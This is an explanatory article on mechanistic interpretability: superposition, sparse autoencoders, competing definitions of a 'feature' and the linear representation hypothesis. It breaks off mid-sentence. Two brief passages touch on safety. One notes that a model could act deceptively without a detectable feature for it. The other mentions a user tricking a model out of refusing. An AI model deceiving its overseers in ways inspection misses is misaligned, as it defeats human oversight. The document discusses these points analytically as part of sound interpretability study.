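# What counts as a feature in a neural network, and whether activations have one correct decomposition

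## Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained neural network computes. A network performs a long series of calculations on lists of numbers, and the intermediate numbers, called activations, have no labels. Researchers split these lists into parts called features, hoping that each part represents one thing, such as a curve in an image or text in a particular language. They disagree about what a feature is and how to tell a correct split from an incorrect one.

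### Layers and activation vectors

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant list called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. A list of $d$ numbers is also an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, so an activation vector has a length and extends some distance along any fixed direction. That distance is the dot product of the activation vector with a vector of length one in that direction.

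Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Every later layer takes its input from this vector through a linear map and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. They alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each token separately. A final matrix turns the stream into scores for possible next tokens.

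An MLP layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$. The first matrix maps the stream vector $x$ to a longer vector, the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and the second matrix maps the result back to the size of the stream. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about 100 neurons for every stream dimension available to carry their results.

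### Why coordinates do not settle the units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the simplest proposal, treating each coordinate of an activation vector as a unit and looking up what it responds to, cannot work everywhere. If we replace a layer's output $h$ with $Mh$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, the next layer computes $WM^{-1}Mh = Wh$, as before.

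Suppose $h = (3, 1)$ and $M$ turns $(a, b)$ into $(a+b,\ a-b)$, so the new vector is $(4, 2)$. A later unit with weights $(1, 0)$ originally received the first number, 3. If its weights are changed to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, it still receives 3 from the new vector. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer the coordinates $(3, 1)$ to $(4, 2)$.

In real transformers the freedom is a little narrower, because a normalisation step between layers rescales each vector according to its length. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that the argument still holds for orthogonal matrices, meaning rotations and reflections, which leave every length unchanged. Rotating the embeddings and everything the layers add to the stream, then undoing the rotation wherever a layer takes its input, produces an equivalent network. The proof covers a normaliser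 called RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Ashkboos and colleagues deal with this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the rotation to a trained model. The rotation changed its loss (its prediction error, about 3.02 beforehand) by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Surprisingly, the coordinates of their 200-million-parameter baseline model did not look arbitrary. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which a random choice of axes would have spread across many coordinates.

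They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error and provisionally blamed Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that if you rotate the parameters, train, and rotate back, plain gradient descent yields the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one. So the axes of the stream can carry traces of the training process. Models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the network does not need those traces.

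In an MLP layer, the change of coordinates no longer cancels, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Applied to $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. If we switch to the other coordinates first, the vector becomes $(0, 2)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and switching back returns $(1, -1)$. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

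### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron often does not correspond to a single feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite the neuron contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it responds to each of these rather than to a shape that cats and cars share. Language models have such neurons too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

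Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation hard to trace, because if two neurons respond to five features each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

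Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed that training can produce this arrangement, using a network small enough to draw. Its input is five numbers $x_1, \dots, x_5$, each of which counts as a feature by construction. Each is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the five numbers into two, $h = Wx$, and the network then tries to restore them:

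$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises the squared errors $(x_i - x_i')^2$, weighted by each feature's assumed importance.

When the features are almost always active, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

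*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a still smaller case to show why sparsity should matter. Two on-or-off features are stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder reads the first as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are right unless the two features are on together, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time, this decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

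The pentagon works on the same principle, with some leakage between features. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if each direction has length one, a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings. A negative bias can remove the small positive ones, but it also shrinks the active feature's own reading.

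These results all come from networks whose features the experimenters chose in advance, and "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and a rotation separates the features completely.

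Bricken and colleagues describe a second way a neuron can become ambiguous. In their example, a model has one on-or-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in one context and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, even without superposition. How much superposition large models contain is also disputed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the units that sparse autoencoders learn.

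### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for undoing superposition. It rests on the assumption that each activation vector $x$ is approximately a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is a non-negative number giving the strength of direction $i$. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. With more directions than dimensions, there are generally infinitely many ways to write the same vector as such a sum. The sum should also be sparse, meaning that nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero on any one input.

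An SAE learns the directions and the strengths together. Its first half, the encoder, computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big),$$

and its second half, the decoder, adds up the directions, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training adjusts the matrices and biases over a great many activation vectors to make this loss small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared error is low when the reconstruction is close to the original activation, and the sum (the L1 penalty) is low when few strengths are nonzero and those are small. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The length of each $d_i$ is fixed because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Later designs keep strengths at zero in other ways,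 such as the TopK SAE, which allows only a fixed number of them to be nonzero at once.

A very small SAE, with two dimensions and three directions, illustrates the effect of the penalty. Its directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, and the encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows. The other parameters are $b = (1, 1)$, an encoder bias of −0.2 for every direction, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The input is the activation vector $x = (3, 1.1)$.

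1. Subtracting $b$ leaves $(2, 0.1)$.
2. The dot products with the three rows are 2, 0.1 and −1.28. Adding the biases gives 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48.
3. ReLU leaves the strengths $(1.8, 0, 0)$, so only the first direction is active.
4. The decoder returns $(1, 1) + 1.8 \times (1, 0) = (2.8, 1)$.
5. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$ and the penalty is $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$, for a loss of 0.77.

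Strengths of 2 and 0.1 on the first two directions would have rebuilt $x$ perfectly, but with a loss of 0.84. The SAE reaches the lowest loss possible with this dictionary by setting the second strength to zero and the first below 2. The loss is the same whether the missing 0.1 was noise or a weak but real feature.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 directions. They chose SAEs over more powerful algorithms partly because SAEs scale to that much data, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm could find structure that the network itself can't use. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to recover structure should be similar to the network's.

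### Latents and features

An SAE returns a dictionary whether or not the network contains anything that corresponds to it, so it helps to have separate terms for what the model uses and what the SAE learns. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) use "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned, which may or may not encode such a concept. Much of the literature uses "feature" more loosely. Bricken and colleagues call the learned units features throughout. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, defines a feature as any single number in a representation, including an SAE's own units.

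One of the best-studied latents, found by Bricken and colleagues in a dictionary of 4,096, fires on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron behaves like this. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the latent off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. This is good evidence that the latent is linked to the network's workings, because the SAE was trained only on activation vectors, not on the model's output.

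But in a random sample, the latent missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. We can't tell from the list of latents whether the SAE has split a single Arabic feature in two or the network itself treats the article separately.

Researchers also want to know how units work together. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, also using a few active latents. It therefore describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. A circuit is a set of units and the weighted connections they use to carry out a computation, such as detecting a long curve from short lines.

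All this work raises the questions of what a feature is and whether one decomposition is right. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they left the question open. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide further, and they are uncertain whether any such set exists.

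## What researchers have meant by "feature"

Whether a network has one correct set of features depends on what counts as a feature, and researchers use the word for different things. A "curve feature" can be a property of an image, that it contains a curve, or the part of the network that responds to curves. The post *What the hell is a representation anyway* suggests sorting out these apparently contradictory uses with a distinction from philosophy between the content of a representation, which is what it represents, and its vehicle, which is whatever does the representing. The distinction affects how we count features, because one neuron can respond to several properties and a network may represent one property in several places.

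*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that interpretability papers call features: single neurons, directions in activation space, the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the nodes of a circuit. All four are things that carry a representation (vehicles), whereas the best-known verbal definitions of "feature" describe what is represented (contents).

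### Three working definitions

In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition of "feature" that covered all the examples they started from. These included neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves, dog heads or particular famous people, and directions in word embeddings that track gender or the difference between singular and plural. Elhage and colleagues found such a definition surprisingly hard to write, and offered three candidates.

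The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. An image of ten black-or-white pixels can take 1,024 forms, so there are $2^{1024}$ different yes-or-no functions of it, a number with 309 digits. Elhage and colleagues object that this definition doesn't distinguish features from mixtures of features. If "cat" and "car" are functions of an image, so are "cat + car" and "cat − car". Both pairs contain the same information, since they are related by the change of coordinates that turned $(3, 1)$ into $(4, 2)$, and neither is preferable under the definition. They think "cat" and "car" are preferable because these seem to be basic abstractions for reasoning about images, and because the same features form reliably in different models. But both criteria go beyond the definition, and the second rests on an empirical claim that could be false.

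The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions whose contributions add up. The permissive definition also makes this trivially true of every network, even an untrained one. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what you take the features to be. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then each coordinate of an activation vector is a feature whose direction is that coordinate's axis, and every activation vector is the sum of these features' contributions.

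Another definition restricts features to properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues reject this because of networks such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold relies on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised, we would still want to call that structure a feature. Under this definition, it would become one only when somebody understood it, even though the network hadn't changed. The restriction also may not exclude mixtures, since people can understand "a cat or a car".

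When Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because vision models of many sizes above some minimum have curve-detecting neurons. A property that today's networks represent only through polysemantic neurons also qualifies if a larger network would give it its own neuron. The unknown chemical structure can qualify too, since a feature doesn't have to be something people understand.

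They call this definition "slightly circular". We can't tell whether a neuron is dedicated to a single property without already knowing what counts as one property. The InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, for example, is in a sense dedicated to the property "cat face, car front or cat leg". The word "reliably" helps, because such an odd mixture presumably wouldn't recur from network to network, but then the definition depends on different networks learning the same units.

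The phrase "sufficiently large" causes a different problem, which is that failing to find a dedicated neuron doesn't rule out a feature, since a larger network might have one. As long as features differ in importance, Elhage and colleagues expect each one to get its own neuron at some size of network. But there may be no size at which *every* feature has one, because an arbitrarily large network can keep a large fraction of its features in superposition. Finding a dedicated neuron across many models is still good evidence for a feature. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is unhelpful for features that researchers only hypothesise about or observe in superposition, which is by far the more common case.

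The definition also describes the network under study in terms of a larger one that may not exist. This makes sense if small networks approximate larger, sparser ones that have a neuron for each feature, as Elhage and colleagues hypothesise. If larger networks solve the task differently, their neurons could correspond to properties that the small network never uses.

### Primitives, properties and stipulated variables

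Interpretability researchers often define features as the basic variables of the algorithm the network runs. They compare interpreting a network to decompiling software, which means reconstructing readable source code from machine code. But a decompiler can produce a program that behaves exactly like the original without recovering the variables its programmer used, and a network may not run any single clean algorithm. Even for small networks trained on modular addition, researchers have given a series of different accounts of what one layer computes. The clearest examples of such variables all come from small networks like these, trained on algorithmic tasks.

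In everyday research the standard is lower. A feature is a noticeable property of the input that the network represents and that a researcher can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent meets this standard, but that doesn't show that the network's algorithm has a variable for Arabic.

Theoretical work often stipulates its features. Elhage and colleagues called each input number in their toy model a feature. One number might stand for a floppy ear, another for a mention of a particular famous person. Because they had defined the features themselves, they could say that superposition is the "ground truth" of the toy model and not just a convenient reading of it. But this definition doesn't provide a way to find features in a network where nobody stipulated them. Moving between these senses of "feature" is likely to confuse people,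 for example when someone uses a theorem about stipulated variables to argue that an SAE has found a network's primitives.

There is also a range of possibilities between a true primitive and a memorised case. Suppose a network receives two digits from 0 to 9 and outputs whether their sum is even. We could describe it with any of these sets of features:

- 100 features, one for each pair of digits;
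- four features, one for each combination of odd and even;
- two features, one for whether the first digit is odd and one for whether the second is.

All three descriptions predict the output correctly on all 100 inputs, so we can't tell which is right from the network's outputs alone. We might be able to tell by changing its internal activity. If the network stores the oddness of the first digit as a variable, flipping that variable should reverse the answer whatever the second digit is. If it has memorised 100 separate answers, no single variable will have that effect.

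The descriptions further from the primitives can still be useful. Software testers divide inputs into classes that they expect a program to treat alike, and test one input from each class. If the network's internals behave the same way within each of the four combinations, four tests can replace 100. For facts with no rule behind them, such as celebrities' birthdays, a list of memorised cases may be the correct account. But a list of 100 pairs can't be used to predict how the network will handle a new input, such as 12 and 7, while the two-variable description at least gives a prediction.

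Enlarging an SAE can push it towards memorisation. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) credits Leo Gao of OpenAI with observing that a wide enough SAE could learn one direction for every data point. Smith compares such an SAE to Funes, the Borges character who remembers everything, gives each number a personal name, and can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

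### Definitions that require prediction and causation

Some recent definitions start from what a researcher can test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature of a concept as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface, rather than as the concept itself. The structure's activation must predict whether the concept is present or expressed. The structure must also be causally relevant to this, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the related behaviour.

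Joshi and colleagues describe a case that shows why prediction alone is not enough. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. A linear probe on BERT, an early transformer language model, identifies parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy, which people often take to show that BERT represents them. But similar probes also score well on labels assigned at random, so some of the accuracy can come from the probe memorising its training data. And when researchers removed the information the part-of-speech probe had used, BERT's language modelling got only slightly worse, so the network seems to make little use of part of speech even though a probe can find it in the activations.

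Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a representation (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin) as a feature, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. The direction found by the part-of-speech probe is a feature on their definition, though perhaps an unimportant one, but it probably isn't on the definition of Barez and colleagues. Both groups still want causal evidence before anyone claims that a network uses the direction.

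How much that evidence proves is another matter. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing a request:

- If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there.
- If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested.
- If a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a user had tricked it into complying, then we know something about that prompt only.

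A direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several structures, spread over many layers, that represent refusal. None of this therefore shows that anyone has found the only refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about their own definition.

The operational definition does not give a unique decomposition, because it sets no threshold for either test and a slightly wrong direction can pass both. If we push activations one unit along a direction tilted 20° from a good one, we still move them 0.94 units along the good one. Unless the tests are strict, a cone of directions qualifies as features of the same concept.

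The definition also relies on the word "concept". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, and they allow for concepts that humans have no words for. AlphaFold's hypothetical chemical structure would therefore count as a concept, although elsewhere in the survey they reserve "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. The "cat + car" problem remains, because a direction for that mixture could predict when a cat or a car is present and influence what the model says about both. To exclude it, we have to say that "cat or car" isn't a distinct unit, and neither test shows that.

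### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that research on SAEs tends to conflate several claims. Smith calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and uses "feature" for whatever the atom represents. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as atoms. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The monosemanticity assumption is that each atom stands for one thing that people can understand in isolation.

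Either of the last two claims could be true without the other. A network might do everything with directions, many of which mean nothing to us, or it might represent only things we can understand, but in a more complicated format than directions. If both claims are true, a large enough catalogue of atoms would completely describe the network. Smith calls this combination the strong feature hypothesis and thinks that the sufficiently-large-network definition presupposes it, because that definition assumes both that the input has natural properties and that a large enough network would give each one an atom.

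Few researchers state the strong hypothesis outright, and Smith accepts that many hold more nuanced views. But some plans for making AI safe depend on it. If a catalogue of features were complete, researchers could check that it contained nothing dangerous. Elhage and colleagues raise this possibility but note that a model that represents the world will have to represent deception, so the useful finding would be that certain circuits don't use features for deceptive behaviour. Even that finding would give little assurance if the model could act deceptively without such a feature.

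Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported. In later comments on the post, Smith said the evidence showed only that one can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of linear representation, and admitted that going from there to "some or many" features was a bit of a leap. The strong hypothesis requires a much bigger leap. We can infer little from a long list of successes about the parts of a network that nobody has explained, especially when the methods used look only for directions.

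Smith's first argument against monosemanticity uses the word "dog". Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, whether "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, and whether a network should have a separate feature for each or treat one as a variation of the other. People understand both words equally well, so whether people can understand a concept doesn't determine how many features there are. Smith accepts that one unit can be more monosemantic than another, and that a network might well have an atom for dogs, but doubts whether the world comes already divided into simple concepts for a network to match.

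Definitions that require a feature to be a recognisable property of the input would exclude something like a loop counter, the variable a program uses to record how many times it has repeated a step. A loop counter has a simple, definite role, but it doesn't correspond to any property of the program's input or output. A network could devote an atom to something similar. The strong linear hypothesis allows for such an atom, and so does the definition of a feature as any function of the input, since every internal variable of a deterministic network is a function of its input.

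A researcher who judges atoms by reading the text they fire on could also dismiss a loop counter as uninterpretable, because understanding it requires understanding the procedure it belongs to. Smith did not present a loop counter from a language model, and the nearest example, a feature for the *n*th item in a list, still tracks something in the input. But Smith saw no reason why transformers shouldn't have such intermediate variables unless they can only do shallow computations, which would be a strong claim.

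Smith also asks how much it explains to say that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". The label "Arabic" fits both an atom that only checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet and a very different one that is also sensitive to grammar. In a later review of the post, Smith argued more generally that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith now thinks this objection was always enough to refute versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity, and that the post's title should have said "is wrong" rather than "could be wrong".

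That seems right as a criticism of treating a label as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out the more modest view that networks store information mainly as directions, whatever the directions mean. Smith calls this view more defensible but remains sceptical of it.

### Rules that a network follows but does not store

Under all these definitions, each feature corresponds to something inside the network. Smith, drawing on Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, argues that a system can know something without containing any such thing. Dennett calls a representation explicit if some part of the system stands for the thing represented, as a cell in a spreadsheet does. Tacit knowledge consists only in how the system is disposed to behave.

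A collection of circuits and rules of thumb could produce only legal knight moves in chess without any part of it representing the rule about knights. If a player chooses moves by consulting a representation of the board in their head, we still have to explain how they choose a move on that inner board, and adding another inner board won't help. At some point the player, or a network, must simply act in accordance with the rule.

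A network's output can follow a rule that none of its activations represents. For example, a small network with one hidden unit can compute the larger of two numbers as $b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. For $a = 5$ and $b = 2$ it gives $2 + 3 = 5$, and for $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ it gives $5 + 0 = 5$. Swapping the inputs never changes the output. But the hidden unit, which equals 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, does not represent that rule, and neither does anything else in the network. The rule holds because of how the weights combine, so a complete list of what each activation represents would not include it.

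Smith's larger example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. If it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result, the reasons for the choice may not be written down anywhere in the program. The program must record the choice itself, but that record is much less informative. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that repeatedly calls a network, so the example is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and uses the example only to show that tacit computation exists.

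A defender of the strong hypothesis could reply that it concerns only the features a network uses, and that a rule nobody can find inside the network isn't one of them. Some definitions of representation do exclude tacit knowledge. But defenders who reply this way can no longer claim that a catalogue of features would be a complete guide to behaviour. Smith draws a comparison with bacteria, which pursue reproductive success quite effectively without representing it as a goal. Even if we decide that a bacterium doesn't "really" represent the goal, we still have to expect it to behave as if it did, and the same would apply to a network that pursued a goal tacitly. It is an open empirical question how much of what language models do is tacit in this sense, and we can't answer it from the chess examples.

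### Whether the definition can wait

Every definition so far has problems, and one response is that researchers don't need a final one yet. Elhage and colleagues say that they aren't "overly attached" to their preferred definition and that it is probably important not to settle on one too early. They cite Imre Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*, in which an imaginary class keeps revising its definition of a polyhedron as it finds counterexamples to a theorem about polyhedra. The class reaches a good definition at the end of its research, and would have learned less if it had insisted on having one first.

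This is a reasonable defence, and the search for directions has produced many results without an agreed definition. But Lakatos's students make progress because each definition is precise enough for someone to find a counterexample. In the discussion under the post, Smith complains that researchers often left the feature hypothesis vague, which makes it hard to disprove, and that they commonly rescue it by making "feature" vaguer still. One reader points out that researchers can't use existing techniques to tell whether the strong linear hypothesis is false or is true of features that humans can't interpret.

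When pressed for something testable, Smith defined a feature, for the strong hypothesis, as a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. If the hypothesis is true, any mechanism in the network can be usefully broken down into such directions, so a mechanism that can't be is evidence against it. Another reader asked whether MLP layers, which are nonlinear, were an obvious counterexample. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but said "Toy Models of Superposition" had raised the hope that MLPs also mostly manipulate directions, with everything else behaving like noise. Smith also thought that the stronger versions of the hypothesis predict a set of true features on which a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge, but knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models.

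## Features as directions: the formal definitions

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for new papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and counted 11 in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They found that the phrase often means different things in different papers, and they share Smith's worry that the vaguer versions of the hypothesis are hard to disprove.

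Researchers have proposed more exact definitions of a feature, based on how features' contributions combine, on pairs of words that differ in a single respect, or on what a decoder can recover from the activations.

### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition of a linear representation, in which features are directions that add up, conflates two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and Olah kept only that one, as a pair of conditions:

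- **Composition as addition:** the network represents several features together by the sum of the vectors it uses for each alone.
- **Intensity as scaling:** a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector pointing the same way.

We can write both conditions as

$$h = b + \sum_i s_i u_i, \qquad s_i \ge 0,\quad u_i \in U_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant, $s_i$ is the intensity of feature $i$, and $U_i$ is the set of vectors the feature can take at intensity 1. For an ordinary feature, $U_i$ contains one vector. If it contains a continuous range of them, such as a circle, the feature has more than one dimension but can still be linear in Olah's sense.

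A network would violate scaling if it represented mild praise as $(1, 0)$ and strong praise as $(0, 1)$. It would violate addition if its vector for "French" changed whenever the text was also about food. Olah thinks such violations would matter far more than the discovery of multidimensional features, because researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights. A weight matrix acts on a sum term by term, $W(u_1 + u_2) = Wu_1 + Wu_2$, so as long as features add, we can separately work out what each one contributes to the next layer's input.

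The conditions do not fix the number of features. The vector $(3, 1)$ can be written as $3 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1)$ or as $2 \times (1, 1) + 1 \times (1, -1)$, and both descriptions obey addition and scaling. To describe $(1, 3)$ without negative intensities, the second description needs another direction, $(-1, 1)$. So the same activations can have two features or three. The count is even less definite with multidimensional features, because scaling any one vector in $U_i$ traces out a ray with a fixed meaning. Olah points out that counting every ray as a feature would give infinitely many.

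We need a list of features to test the conditions directly, because we have to know which ones are present and how strongly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can look for directions without a list, but it relies on a further assumption, sparsity, to choose between descriptions like the two above.

### Directions from pairs of words

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) identified three uses of the term "linear representation": parallel differences between word vectors, as in "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man"; concepts that a linear probe can measure; and concepts that a researcher can change by adding a vector. They looked for a definition that would connect all three.

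Their definition concerns the last step of a language model. The final layer turns a context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, every word $y$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $\gamma(y)$, and the model assigns the next word the probability

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

A concept, for Park and his co-authors, is anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify it by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ that differ only in that concept. For the concept male⇒female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". The concept $W$ has a linear representation if there is one vector $\bar\gamma_W$ such that every pair satisfies

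$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The number $\alpha$ can vary from pair to pair, but the direction can't.

The link to probing takes one line of algebra. If the next word is going to be either "king" or "queen", then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma_W.$$

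So $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a linear probe for gender, and it should be less confounded than a probe trained on text. If French text were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could learn to detect French as well as gender. The counterfactual pairs avoid this problem by holding the language constant.

Steering adds a vector $v$ to $\lambda(x)$, which changes the log-odds above by $\alpha\,v^\top\bar\gamma_W$. To change gender without changing another concept $Z$, we need $v^\top\bar\gamma_W > 0$ and $v^\top\bar\gamma_Z = 0$. We can only reasonably require this if $W$ and $Z$ are *causally separable*, meaning that every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because they can't vary independently.

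A good probe is not always a good steering vector. Suppose the gender direction is $(1, 0)$ and the English⇒French direction is $(1, 1)$, with $\alpha = 1$ for both. Adding $(1, 0)$ raises both the log-odds of female over male and the log-odds of French over English by 1. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the first by 1 and does not change the second.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general reason. Probes and steering vectors are both lists of $d$ numbers, but they transform differently when we change the coordinates of the activation space. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, a steering vector $(1, 1)$ has to become $(2, 1)$ to have the same effect, while a probe $(1, 1)$ has to become $(\tfrac12, 1)$ to give the same reading. They prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors stays valid under every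 such change, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses about different mathematical objects.

### The causal inner product

To turn one kind of vector into the other, we need an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one, and the others have the form $a^\top M b$ for a suitable matrix $M$. Training gives no reason to prefer the dot product, because multiplying every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but can change the angles between the word vectors. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two concept directions could therefore result from the choice of coordinates.

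Park and colleagues use meaning to choose the rule. A *causal inner product* is one under which any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal:

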